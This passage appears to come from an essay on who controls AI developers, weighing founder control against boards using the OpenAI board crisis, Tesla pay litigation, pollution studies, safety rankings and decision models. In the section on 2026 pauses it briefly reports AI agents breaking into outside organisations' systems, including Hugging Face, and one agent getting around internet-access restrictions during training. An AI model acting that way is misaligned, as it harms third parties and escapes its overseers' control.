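Sam Altman had much less formal protection than Ford because he held no controlling stake in OpenAI. After Musk's bid for control failed in 2017, the company ended up with a structure in which no individual had final authority.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later.

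More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees joined the revolt that brought Sam Altman back within five days of his firing. Mira Murati signed their letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman. A law firm later reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board and found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

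Nobody successfully challenged the OpenAI board's right to dismiss Sam Altman, but the board lost because it couldn't keep the company together afterwards. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, which had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, the board would have had little left to govern. Microsoft had no board seat or vote on the decision, but its job offers made the employees' threat to leave believable.

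The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They told Microsoft only minutes beforehand and had not prepared a case that employees could judge. A board with a clear explanation, a respected successor and a few allies might have prevailed. Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, and the company usually carries on. The OpenAI board's failure is strong evidence that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive isn't enough, but weaker evidence that boards in general can't use that right.

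In a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which was supposed to review models before release. When a lawyer asked if she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she replied "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). She also said that by late 2023 he had not always been candid with her.

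Murati now runs a rival company, and the court never ruled on her account. If it is accurate, a safety check can fail because a senior executive says a particular case is exempt, even if nobody abolishes the check or outvotes the people responsible for it. Murati was senior and knowledgeable enough to doubt what the executive told her, but a new employee might have believed him. The directors met occasionally and relied on managers for most of what they knew, so they would have been even less likely to notice.

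OpenAI has had stronger formal checks since its restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent appoints the directors of the for-profit business and can remove them at any time. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce conditions they negotiated. However, when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman. A nonprofit board that shares most of its members with the business board is unlikely to overrule it often.

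A future board might have more success against a popular chief executive than the 2023 board did, because the staff's threat to leave will protect him less as AI takes over their work. The outcome would then depend largely on who could give the AI systems orders or cut off their computing power. If the chief executive controlled the passwords, he might still control the systems after the directors dismissed him.

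### Musk's pay at Tesla

Musk has never had a majority of the votes at Tesla, the electric-car company he runs. In 2018, when he held about 22% of the shares, its board offered him stock options that could be worth up to $56 billion if the company met ambitious targets. Shareholders approved the deal, but Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued in Delaware.

Tornetta won at trial in January 2024, when Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled the award. She found that Musk had in effect controlled the negotiations despite his minority stake, because several of the directors had close personal or financial ties to him. Nobody had really bargained against him, and shareholders had voted without knowing this. At Tesla's request, shareholders then approved the same award again and agreed to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas, but McCormick still refused to restore the award.

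In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court gave Musk his options back. It held that cancelling them was the wrong remedy because it left him unpaid for six years of work, and it awarded Tesla one dollar in damages. In a case that lasted more than seven years, a man with nine shares held up the largest pay award in corporate history for almost two years but didn't stop it.

The litigation also changed what Musk asked for elsewhere. Mint notes that SpaceX's structure addresses some of his frustrations at Tesla, where shareholders kept suing him and activists called for his dismissal. Under SpaceX's bylaws, Tornetta would have needed about 392 million shares to sue, instead of nine. Ford responded to a lawsuit by buying out the people who could sue, but Musk could get a similar result without a buyout by writing the rules before he sold shares to the public.

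Even at Tesla, most shareholders sided with Musk when they had a choice. In January 2024 he said he would rather develop AI and robotics outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of the votes. In October 2025 he told investors he was worried about building a "robot army" and then being ousted. The following month, shareholders approved a new award that could be worth around $1 trillion and would raise his stake to roughly 25%. Some probably thought he deserved it. Others may have feared that he would take his best ideas to another company, as he had threatened.

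### Leverage and legal rights

In several of these disputes, the side that won could leave and take something valuable with it. Henry Ford could start another car company in 1919. OpenAI's employees could go to Microsoft, and Musk could build his robots elsewhere. Eleanor Ford could sell her shares to an outsider. The Dodge brothers and Tornetta won important rulings, but neither could hurt the business by leaving, and the men they sued ended up with more control.

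A corporation's legal structure may not restrain its leader, because the chief executives who most need restraint are often the hardest to replace. A founder who has recruited the engineers, won over the investors and kept the important relationships to himself can be almost as secure in his job with no shares as with half of them. To be able to dismiss him, directors have to prepare long before they want to, by getting to know other possible leaders and making sure that computing contracts don't depend on his goodwill.

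Courts can also be too slow. The Dodge brothers waited more than two years for a final ruling, and Tornetta waited more than seven to be awarded one dollar. Such delays may be tolerable when the dispute is over money, because a court can order somebody to pay it back. But a company can release an AI system in an afternoon, and only people inside the company who know about the release beforehand are likely to stop it in time.

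The ability to overrule a leader also doesn't help if the people who have it want something worse. The Dodge brothers wanted more profit, and OpenAI's employees and Microsoft also had money at stake. A chief executive who wanted to delay a dangerous product could face similar opposition. More checks make it harder for one person either to do something terrible or to prevent it.

Still, the companies in the table differ in whether directors can remove the person in charge, and that could matter a lot. If Microsoft's directors learned that their chief executive was planning something catastrophic, they could dismiss him that day, and most of his staff would probably obey his successor. Anthropic's trust could achieve the same result if its four directors voted together. SpaceX's directors could resign, complain to a regulator or tell the newspapers, but they could not remove Musk.

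SpaceX has a board and many shareholders, but none of them can dismiss Elon Musk, who runs it. One family owned all of Ford, and in 1945 it removed Henry Ford from control of the company. Anyone judging an AI developer should therefore ask who could dismiss its leader now, how they would learn that they needed to, and whether the engineers would stay afterward.

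## Whether ownership changes how much harm a firm does

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift predicts that firms listed on the stock market will give less weight to the harm they cause than privately held firms do. This suggests that a founder whom nobody can dismiss might run a safer company than a chief executive who answers to thousands of shareholders. Nobody can test this on AGI, but economists have compared the pollution of companies with different kinds of owners and have studied in laboratory experiments how people behave when they share the blame for something.

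### Public and private polluters

Large American emitters have to report their greenhouse gases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so this harm is easier to compare across companies than most. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) matched EPA records with the accounts of 2,345 firms from 2007 to 2016, though only some of these firms had to report emissions. It compared public firms with private ones, allowing for differences in industry, state, year, revenue, assets, debt and equipment.

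Shive and Forster found that independent private firms emitted about a third less than comparable public firms. The gap was 72% in the EPA's separate records for the heaviest emitters. Private firms owned by private equity funds, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, polluted about as much as public firms. The independent firms also faced fewer EPA penalties, although this result was weaker when Shive and Forster paired each private firm with a public one of similar size.

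The gap was much smaller where Shive and Forster could measure output well. For electric utilities, they could adjust for the amount of electricity each company generated, and private independent firms then emitted only about a fifth less than publicly traded ones. Adjusting for the age of the generators halved this difference, which was then no longer statistically significant. Private utilities had slightly newer generators, 24 years old on average compared with 27. Shive and Forster can't tell whether private utilities' owners bought newer equipment partly to pollute less.

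In this study, "private" means only that the shares don't trade publicly, so a private firm can have many owners. The most common type of private energy firm in the sample was a cooperative owned by its customers. Another private firm, Golden Grain Energy, belongs mostly to farmers. Shive and Forster's data didn't let them separate these firms from those with one owner. A cooperative can have thousands of owners with tiny stakes, so some of the cleanest firms in the sample may have had the most dispersed ownership. Customers who live near a power plant also have their own reasons to want clean air.

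Small shareholders have less to gain from pollution than large ones, as in Broccardo and colleagues' DuPont example. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* predicts for the same reason that firms will pollute less when the typical vote belongs to a smaller shareholder. Public firms' higher emissions seem to contradict this prediction, but they don't if cooperatives account for much of the difference.

Shive and Forster also tested whether concentrated power makes people feel more responsible, which should lead public companies whose chief executive also chairs the board to pollute less. They found no such relationship. Emissions were about 7% lower for each extra director on the board, and about 10% lower where mutual funds held ten percentage points more of the shares. These funds may simply prefer cleaner companies, but the pattern is more consistent with the influence of outside scrutiny than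 with one powerful executive's sense of responsibility. There was some evidence that companies in which a single institution held a large stake also had lower emissions, but only after adjusting for several other company characteristics.

The best evidence would come from firms that changed their ownership and little else. Only 21 firms with emissions data switched between public and private, and they generally polluted less when private. But as Shive and Forster point out, a company that leaves the stock market usually changes many other things at the same time.

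### When the parent company doesn't have to pay

Owners may also pollute more because somebody else will pay for the cleanup. A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, made it possible to measure this. Under a federal law called Superfund, the EPA can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. When a subsidiary couldn't afford to pay, courts in some parts of the country made its parent company pay if the parent controlled it or had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only in narrower circumstances, such as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader rules, so parent companies in the stricter regions gained protection they had lacked.

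Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tracked plants owned by 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, accounting for which parent owned each plant and which chemicals the plant used. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others.

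The plants made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output and employment didn't rise. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Plants without a parent company didn't pollute more, so a regional boom or a change in public attitudes is unlikely to explain the result. Investors seem to have noticed too, because shares in the most affected parent companies rose by about 1% in the days around the court hearing.

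The study isolates the effect of liability, since the same owners behaved differently once they no longer had to pay. Sole owners can limit their liability too, so the main result doesn't count against either form of ownership. But plants with publicly traded parents increased their pollution by about 17%. Akey and Appel suggest this may be because public companies pay their executives more in shares and options, which reward risk. Public companies' plants also already released more of each chemical, so they had larger future bills to avoid.

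Even ordinary products can do more damage than a company has to pay for. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, give the example of drug companies whose aggressive marketing of opioids may cause addiction and overdoses that cost far more than the companies' legal liabilities. If AI developers respond to liability as some factories have, requiring them to insure against large accidents might change their behaviour more than a change of owner would.

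### Money or a mouse

Pollution studies can't show what decision-makers were thinking. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people could earn money by letting a healthy mouse die. A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would have killed them anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. The researchers kept the saved mice alive.

In one experiment, 46% of the 124 participants who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others took part in a market, where a seller and a buyer could agree to split €20 and let the mouse die. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less when they dealt with one buyer, and 76% did in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers. Many people concluded that markets weaken moral values, which would be a worrying sign for companies whose shares are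 traded every day.

But Falk and Szech gave the traders ten rounds and counted a seller as willing if he accepted €10 or less in any of them, while the people who decided alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

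| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference to people who decided once, and the small gap after ten rounds could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference, partly because ten rounds give people ten opportunities to be selfish at least once. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's typical choice instead of the most selfish one, about 57% were willing in both ten-round versions, still well above 41%. One possible reason is that people who behaved well in one round feel entitled to behave badly in another.

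An AI company also decides repeatedly whether to release a new system, however many people own it, so repetition could wear down a founder's scruples as easily as a board's. The experiment removes one reason to think that trading shares makes people less moral, but it doesn't test how people decide as a group.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested whether people are more willing to cause harm for money when they decide as part of a group. In the mouse experiment, each person chose once between receiving €10 and sparing mice from being killed. Of the participants, 124 decided alone, each about one mouse. Another 128 were in groups of eight, each group with eight mice, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. The share who took the money was 46.0% among those deciding alone and 58.6% among those in groups, a difference that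 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. People who thought that somebody else in their group would take the money anyway were much more likely to take it themselves. A second experiment, which replaced the mice with a donation for children with cancer, found the same effect.

All the mice in the groups died, but under the experiment's rules this would nearly always have happened even if belonging to a group had no effect on anyone's conscience. A group's mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. If each member had the same 46% chance of taking it as someone deciding alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would be 0.54^8, or about 0.7%.

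Whether a group is safer than one person depends on its voting rule and on how much less responsible its members feel. A company where any one of eight managers could release a dangerous product would resemble this experiment. Suppose instead that a board of eight needed five votes, and that the directors decided independently. If each had a 46% chance of voting for something harmful, the board would approve it only 28% of the time, so it would do less harm than a single person with the same scruples. But if sharing the responsibility raised each director's chance to 58.6%, the board would approve it 56% of the time and do more harm than that person.

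Directors also differ from these participants in ways that could help or hurt. They can argue before they vote, and the minutes record what each of them said, but they may have millions at stake instead of €10. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of their participants would have refused the money whatever they expected the others to do. A few such people on a board could matter a great deal if they were willing to resign or speak publicly.

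### AI developers on one scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a comparison of AI companies' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year to put pressure on companies that might gain a competitive advantage by cutting corners. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on six subjects, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

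Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta was fourth. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud came next, ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all failed. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and xAI's as 0.65.

The ranking is only weak evidence against single-person ownership. Musk controls xAI, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and has controlled it. None of the three companies made the top three, but if the nine places were random, any three given companies would all miss the top three about 24% of the time. Mistral, which has three founders and many outside investors, came last.

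Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk controlled their companies throughout, so single-person control can't explain why one improved and the other got worse. At most, it may have let each man change his company's policies quickly.

The index also measures what companies disclose better than it measures how much harm they do. The reviewers relied on public documents and a company survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit companies that let people download and modify their models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that a score doesn't certify how safely any particular model behaves. A founder who answers to nobody may have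 less reason to fill in a survey, but Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was not among the four that didn't return it.

The reviewers failed all nine companies on the subject that matters most for AGI, their plans for preventing catastrophe from AI as capable as people, and called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Companies with very different owners may all have fallen short because nobody knows how to do this well, or because any company that spends too long trying falls behind its competitors.

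### Promises to pause, and pauses

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Because Anthropic and Meta are controlled so differently, a pressure they share is a more likely cause than ownership.

Anthropic's retreat is the most surprising, because its founders designed the company to resist commercial pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one under which it need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The danger of handing the lead to a careless rival is a reasonable argument for the change, but a company that wasn't designed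 to resist commercial pressure could make the same argument.

Anthropic did pause some of its work six months later. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

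OpenAI paused too. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

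These pauses weaken the claim that a company with profit-seeking investors can't be cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised billions from such investors but still delayed valuable work. However, a pause after an accident is ambiguous evidence of responsibility, because a company may be careful enough to notice an accident but not careful enough to prevent it. The two companies may also have feared lawsuits and new regulation more than another accident. We don't know whether either would have accepted a delay of a year instead of a few weeks.

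Musk and Zuckerberg, the two most powerful founders, disagreed about slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. Altman agreed, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Three days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its models, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

Zuckerberg's delay is the kind of decision that defenders of single-person ownership have in mind, because he could make it without worrying that shareholders would dismiss him. His opposition to a general slowdown also suits a company trying to catch up with its rivals. Musk sacrificed nothing by his endorsement unless his own company slowed down too. These statements alone don't show which of the two would be more careful with AGI.

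### Musk and Grok

Grok, the xAI chatbot, shows more than grades and pauses do about whether one person's opinions end up in a company's products. It answers people publicly on X, the social network that Musk also owns.

In May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had often claimed that white South Africans were being persecuted. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The company didn't name the person, and there is no public evidence that Musk ordered the change.

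In the summer of 2025, Musk complained that Grok relied too much on mainstream news organizations, and promised to fix it. xAI then told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been running for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of other users' posts, so Grok had copied extremists. Musk probably didn't want this result, which embarrassed him. But the instructions fitted his wish for a less politically correct chatbot, and nobody at the company stopped them in time.

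People noticed that Grok 4, a version of xAI's chatbot, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on topics such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison examined Grok's instructions and found none telling it to do this, though many had assumed there was one. He thought Grok probably searched for Musk's opinion because it had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions. An owner's views can thus influence an AI system without anyone intending it, and this is more likely when a company is closely identified with one person.

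The clearest case of direct influence came in the same week. The New York Times reported that a user had complained about Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk has worried about for years.

Other companies put their values into their products too. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, because Google had tuned it to show a wide range of people and hadn't considered when this would be absurd. Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people while it worked on the problem. Many employees had contributed to the mistake, and Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable. At xAI, one man could change overnight what millions of people read about a political question,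 and he could correct a bad answer just as fast, but only if he agreed that it was bad.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk's decisions about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had more serious consequences. Ukraine's army depended on Starlink after Russia invaded in February 2022.

Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said afterwards that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The Ukrainians had thought coverage there was already on, but it never had been. Walter Isaacson gave the best-known version of the story in his 2023 biography of Musk, writing that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage while the drones were on their way. Isaacson later corrected this.

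In July 2025, Reuters reported a different incident, citing people familiar with the order. It said that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory. At least a hundred terminals lost connection, soldiers lost contact with one another, and a plan to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine took the town later that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

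Musk reportedly feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, and people who shared that fear might think he prevented a disaster. Others think his decision led to Ukrainian deaths. Either way, one man made a military decision that neither Ukraine nor the United States had authorized him to make, without needing approval from anyone else at SpaceX. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the American government more influence over the service without changing who owned SpaceX.

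A corporation with dispersed ownership can also withdraw technology from an army. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had protested, and Microsoft had hired outside lawyers to investigate. The public had no vote in either this case or Starlink's, but more people took part in Microsoft's decision, and the company explained it publicly. The process would have been far too slow for a decision needed during a battle.

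### What so few companies can't show

Shive and Forster could compare companies in the same industry and state because they had data on thousands of firms. Only about half a dozen companies are serious contenders to build AGI, and they differ in almost everything that might affect their conduct. Meta was founded in 2004 and earns its money from advertising to billions of people. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, while xAI started in 2023 and had to catch up. If xAI tests its models less thoroughly than Anthropic does, the cause could be Musk's control, his personality or the company's late start.

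Founders also choose their companies' structures. Former OpenAI employees who had left partly over safety concerns started Anthropic in 2021 and gave it a trust to protect its mission. Those concerns could explain both the trust and the company's place at the top of the index, so giving Meta a similar trust wouldn't necessarily make it behave like Anthropic. Similarly, a founder who insists on control may also be unusually willing to take risks, and might take them even if he had to answer to a board.

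Following one company through a change of ownership avoids some of these problems. Twitter was a corporation with dispersed ownership until October 2022, when Musk bought it for $44 billion, took it off the stock market and later renamed it X. He soon dismissed most of its staff. Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech on the site was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before. The service and many of its users were the same, so this is better evidence than a comparison of Meta with OpenAI. But the purchase also left the company with large debts, and Musk had bought it partly because he disliked its rules on what people could say. A different sole owner might have made those rules stricter.

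SpaceX and Anthropic both sold shares to the public in 2026, but the same people kept control of each company. If their safety practices get worse over the next few years, pressure from the stock market will be a more plausible cause than a change of control. However, two companies are a small sample, and increased competition over the same period could also be the cause.

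## Whether one decision-maker errs more than many

A founder who decides alone could be as good a judge as a board, on average, and still be more dangerous. Suppose a board's decisions nearly always turn out fairly well, while a founder's are sometimes brilliant and sometimes disastrous. An investor with shares in a hundred companies might prefer founders, because one great success can make up for several failures. People who have to live with whichever AGI comes first can't spread their risk this way, so how much the quality of decisions varies matters to them as well as the average.

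### Powerful chief executives

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) tested in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* whether companies with powerful chief executives have more variable results. They expected a chief executive who must compromise with colleagues to make fewer extreme decisions, good or bad. They studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, using data from 1992 to 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or also held the other top titles.

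Adams and colleagues found that monthly stock returns varied about 22% more at companies run by a founder than at others, after adjusting for size, age, debt, industry and other factors. Having the chief executive as the only manager on the board had a smaller effect, and having a chief executive with several titles had no clear effect by itself. Companies with powerful chief executives did no worse on average, but they included both the best and the worst performers.

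The effect of a chief executive's power depended on how much freedom managers had in their industry. It was almost zero in industries such as oil refining and utilities, where managers have little room to choose, and large in industries such as machinery, where they have more. AI development probably belongs with the second group, since its leaders choose what to build, how to test it and when to release it.

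Extreme returns tended to follow a change that left the chief executive as the only manager on the board, and they didn't predict such a change. This suggests that volatile companies weren't simply more likely to hand power to one person. The average results are harder to trust because Adams and colleagues started from the 1998 list and looked backwards, which left out companies that had collapsed by then. If powerful founders ran more than their share of those companies, founders' average results were worse than they look.

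These founders also had less power than Musk has at SpaceX. Many could still lose their jobs, so the study may understate how much results vary when nobody can overrule the person in charge.

### National leaders who died in office

Countries usually change leaders for reasons connected with the economy, which makes it hard to tell what the leader contributed. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths is more or less random with respect to the economy. They left out assassinations, which may happen because a country is already in trouble.

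Jones and Olken's data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 usable deaths of leaders. They compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. Growth changed considerably more around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that leaders affect it. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year.

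The effect came from autocracies, where it was an estimated 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that difference would make an economy more than a fifth larger. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained them.

Growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a leader died, and the average change was close to zero. But one autocrat can be much better or worse for growth than the next. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year under his successor. The near-zero average change doesn't mean that autocracy is as good as democracy on average, because a dead autocrat's successor was often another autocrat.

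### Leadership or luck

Some leaders preside over good years by chance. To find out how often, Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times, keeping the length of each leader's term. If leaders matter, growth should fit the real terms of office better than the shuffled ones.

For all countries together, only three of the 1,000 shuffles fitted better than the real order. Chance alone would produce a fit as good as the real one about 5% of the time for countries that had always been autocracies, and about 51% of the time for countries that had always been democracies. The estimated effect for all leaders was again about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. These results support Jones and Olken using every change of leader, but a clear result for autocracies and an unclear one for democracies doesn't prove that the two groups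 differ.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings dispute the contrast. They estimate each leader's contribution separately and find that few leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to have one than leaders of democracies. They also find that average growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor guide to the leader's true contribution. So Mao and Machel are weak evidence by themselves. It is fairly well established that leaders differ, but less certain that they differ more when nobody restrains them.

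The evidence on companies is weaker still. Berry and Fowler applied their test to nearly 600 large American firms from 1970 onwards and found a significant effect of chief executives on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash the firm held. With nine independent tests, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance about 37% of the time. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021) describes a study in which Bris and Zargari attribute only about 2% of the variation in stock returns to chief executives.

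These results don't directly contradict Adams and colleagues, because Berry and Fowler didn't separate powerful chief executives from weak ones. Founders ran only 9% of the companies in the 2005 sample in a typical year, so even a large effect among founders could disappear in an average over all chief executives. Berry and Fowler also point out that good hiring could make leaders look unimportant. If boards always chose similar, competent people, replacing one with another would change little, even though replacing one with a random person might change a lot.

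### Why spread matters more when a mistake is permanent

A modest difference in spread can make a large difference to the chance of disaster. Suppose a company's major decisions have an average score of 10, whoever makes them, but the standard deviation is 10 under a board and 12.2 under a founder, the same 22% difference as in the stock returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the founder makes an ordinary mistake, scoring below zero, 21% of the time, compared with 16% for the board. The founder makes a catastrophic one, scoring below −30, about 52 times in 100,000, compared with about 3 for the board, or roughly 16 times as often.

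The single decision-maker is also 16 times as likely to score above 50. In most businesses that would be a fair trade for the added risk of a very bad decision, but not if a score below −30 means extinction, because no later success could make up for it. Missing a brilliant decision usually does less harm, since somebody can make it later.

The numbers are only an illustration, since a volatile share price is very different from a dangerous AI system and nobody knows what probability distribution catastrophes follow. But under many distributions, if two owners are equally good on average, the one whose decisions vary more will usually produce extreme failures more often.

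Centralization may also make leadership less consistent over time. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in a theoretical model that the quality of managers varies more over time where the authority to appoint them is more centralized. A very capable leader can appoint good people throughout the organization, but a bad one can presumably fill it with people who won't notice his mistakes.

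### One approval or several

Whether several people make fewer mistakes than one depends on how many of them have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements. In a "polyarchy", two firms can each take up a project on their own, so the second can still accept a project the first rejects. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from a lower office and then from a higher one.

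If reviewers judge independently and each approves a project with probability *p*, the polyarchy goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the hierarchy with probability *p*². Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous AI release 20% of the time and rightly approves a safe one 80% of the time. The polyarchy releases 36% of the dangerous systems and 96% of the safe ones. The hierarchy releases 4% of the dangerous systems, but only 64% of the safe ones.

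No arrangement of the same reviewers avoids both kinds of error. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking partly of market economies, where an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another. Having other firms to try is a great advantage when the worst result is a failed product, but it becomes dangerous when a single wrong approval can harm everybody.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe a danger they call the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take some action alone and they disagree about whether it would do good, the most optimistic member acts, even if everyone else thinks it is a mistake. This can happen without anyone being selfish or careless.

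For example, suppose releasing a certain AI system would do harm worth 100. Five companies each estimate the effect, and their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 120. Any one company has about a 20% chance of thinking the release would be beneficial, but the most optimistic of the five estimates averages about +40. The company that made that estimate may sincerely believe that releasing the system would help the world.

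A company that decides to release a technology should doubt its decision if four equally capable rivals could have released something similar and chose not to. They may know something it doesn't. In a race, the company can easily overlook this by assuming its rivals are just slow.

### Rivals and committees

The same 20% error rate shows how ownership and competition combine. A single owner wrongly approves a dangerous release with probability 0.20. A board of five that decides by majority approves it only if at least three directors make the mistake. With independent directors, the probability is:

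10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five companies independently face the same decision, the public is safe only if all of them get it right. When one person runs each company and has an 80% chance of deciding correctly, the chance that at least one company makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When each company has a board of five with a 94.2% chance of deciding correctly, it is 1 − 0.942⁵, or about 26%.

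| | One person decides in each firm | A majority of five decides in each firm |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.20 | 0.058 |
| Five rival firms | 0.67 | 0.26 |

With five companies that each have one owner, the risk is 0.67. Giving every company a board cuts it to 0.26, while having only one company cuts it to 0.20, even if one person still runs that company. The number of competitors can therefore matter as much as the form of ownership. On these numbers, one founder with no competitors is safer than four or more competing companies with excellent boards.

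This doesn't make a monopoly desirable, because the calculation covers only mistaken releases. A single founder with no rivals would be in the best position to seize power. Competition may also make each decision worse by rushing owners of every kind. If rushing raised each person's error rate from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk of a mistaken release from five companies with boards would rise from 0.26 to 0.59.

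The five owners could keep their companies and agree that none of them would release a system until at least three of the five thought it was safe. The risk would then fall from 0.67 to 0.058, the same as for one company with a board. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly suggest that people in this position should defer to what the group would decide. But an owner who thinks the others are wrong will be strongly tempted to break the agreement, and he may make a fortune if he does.

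### Directors who think alike

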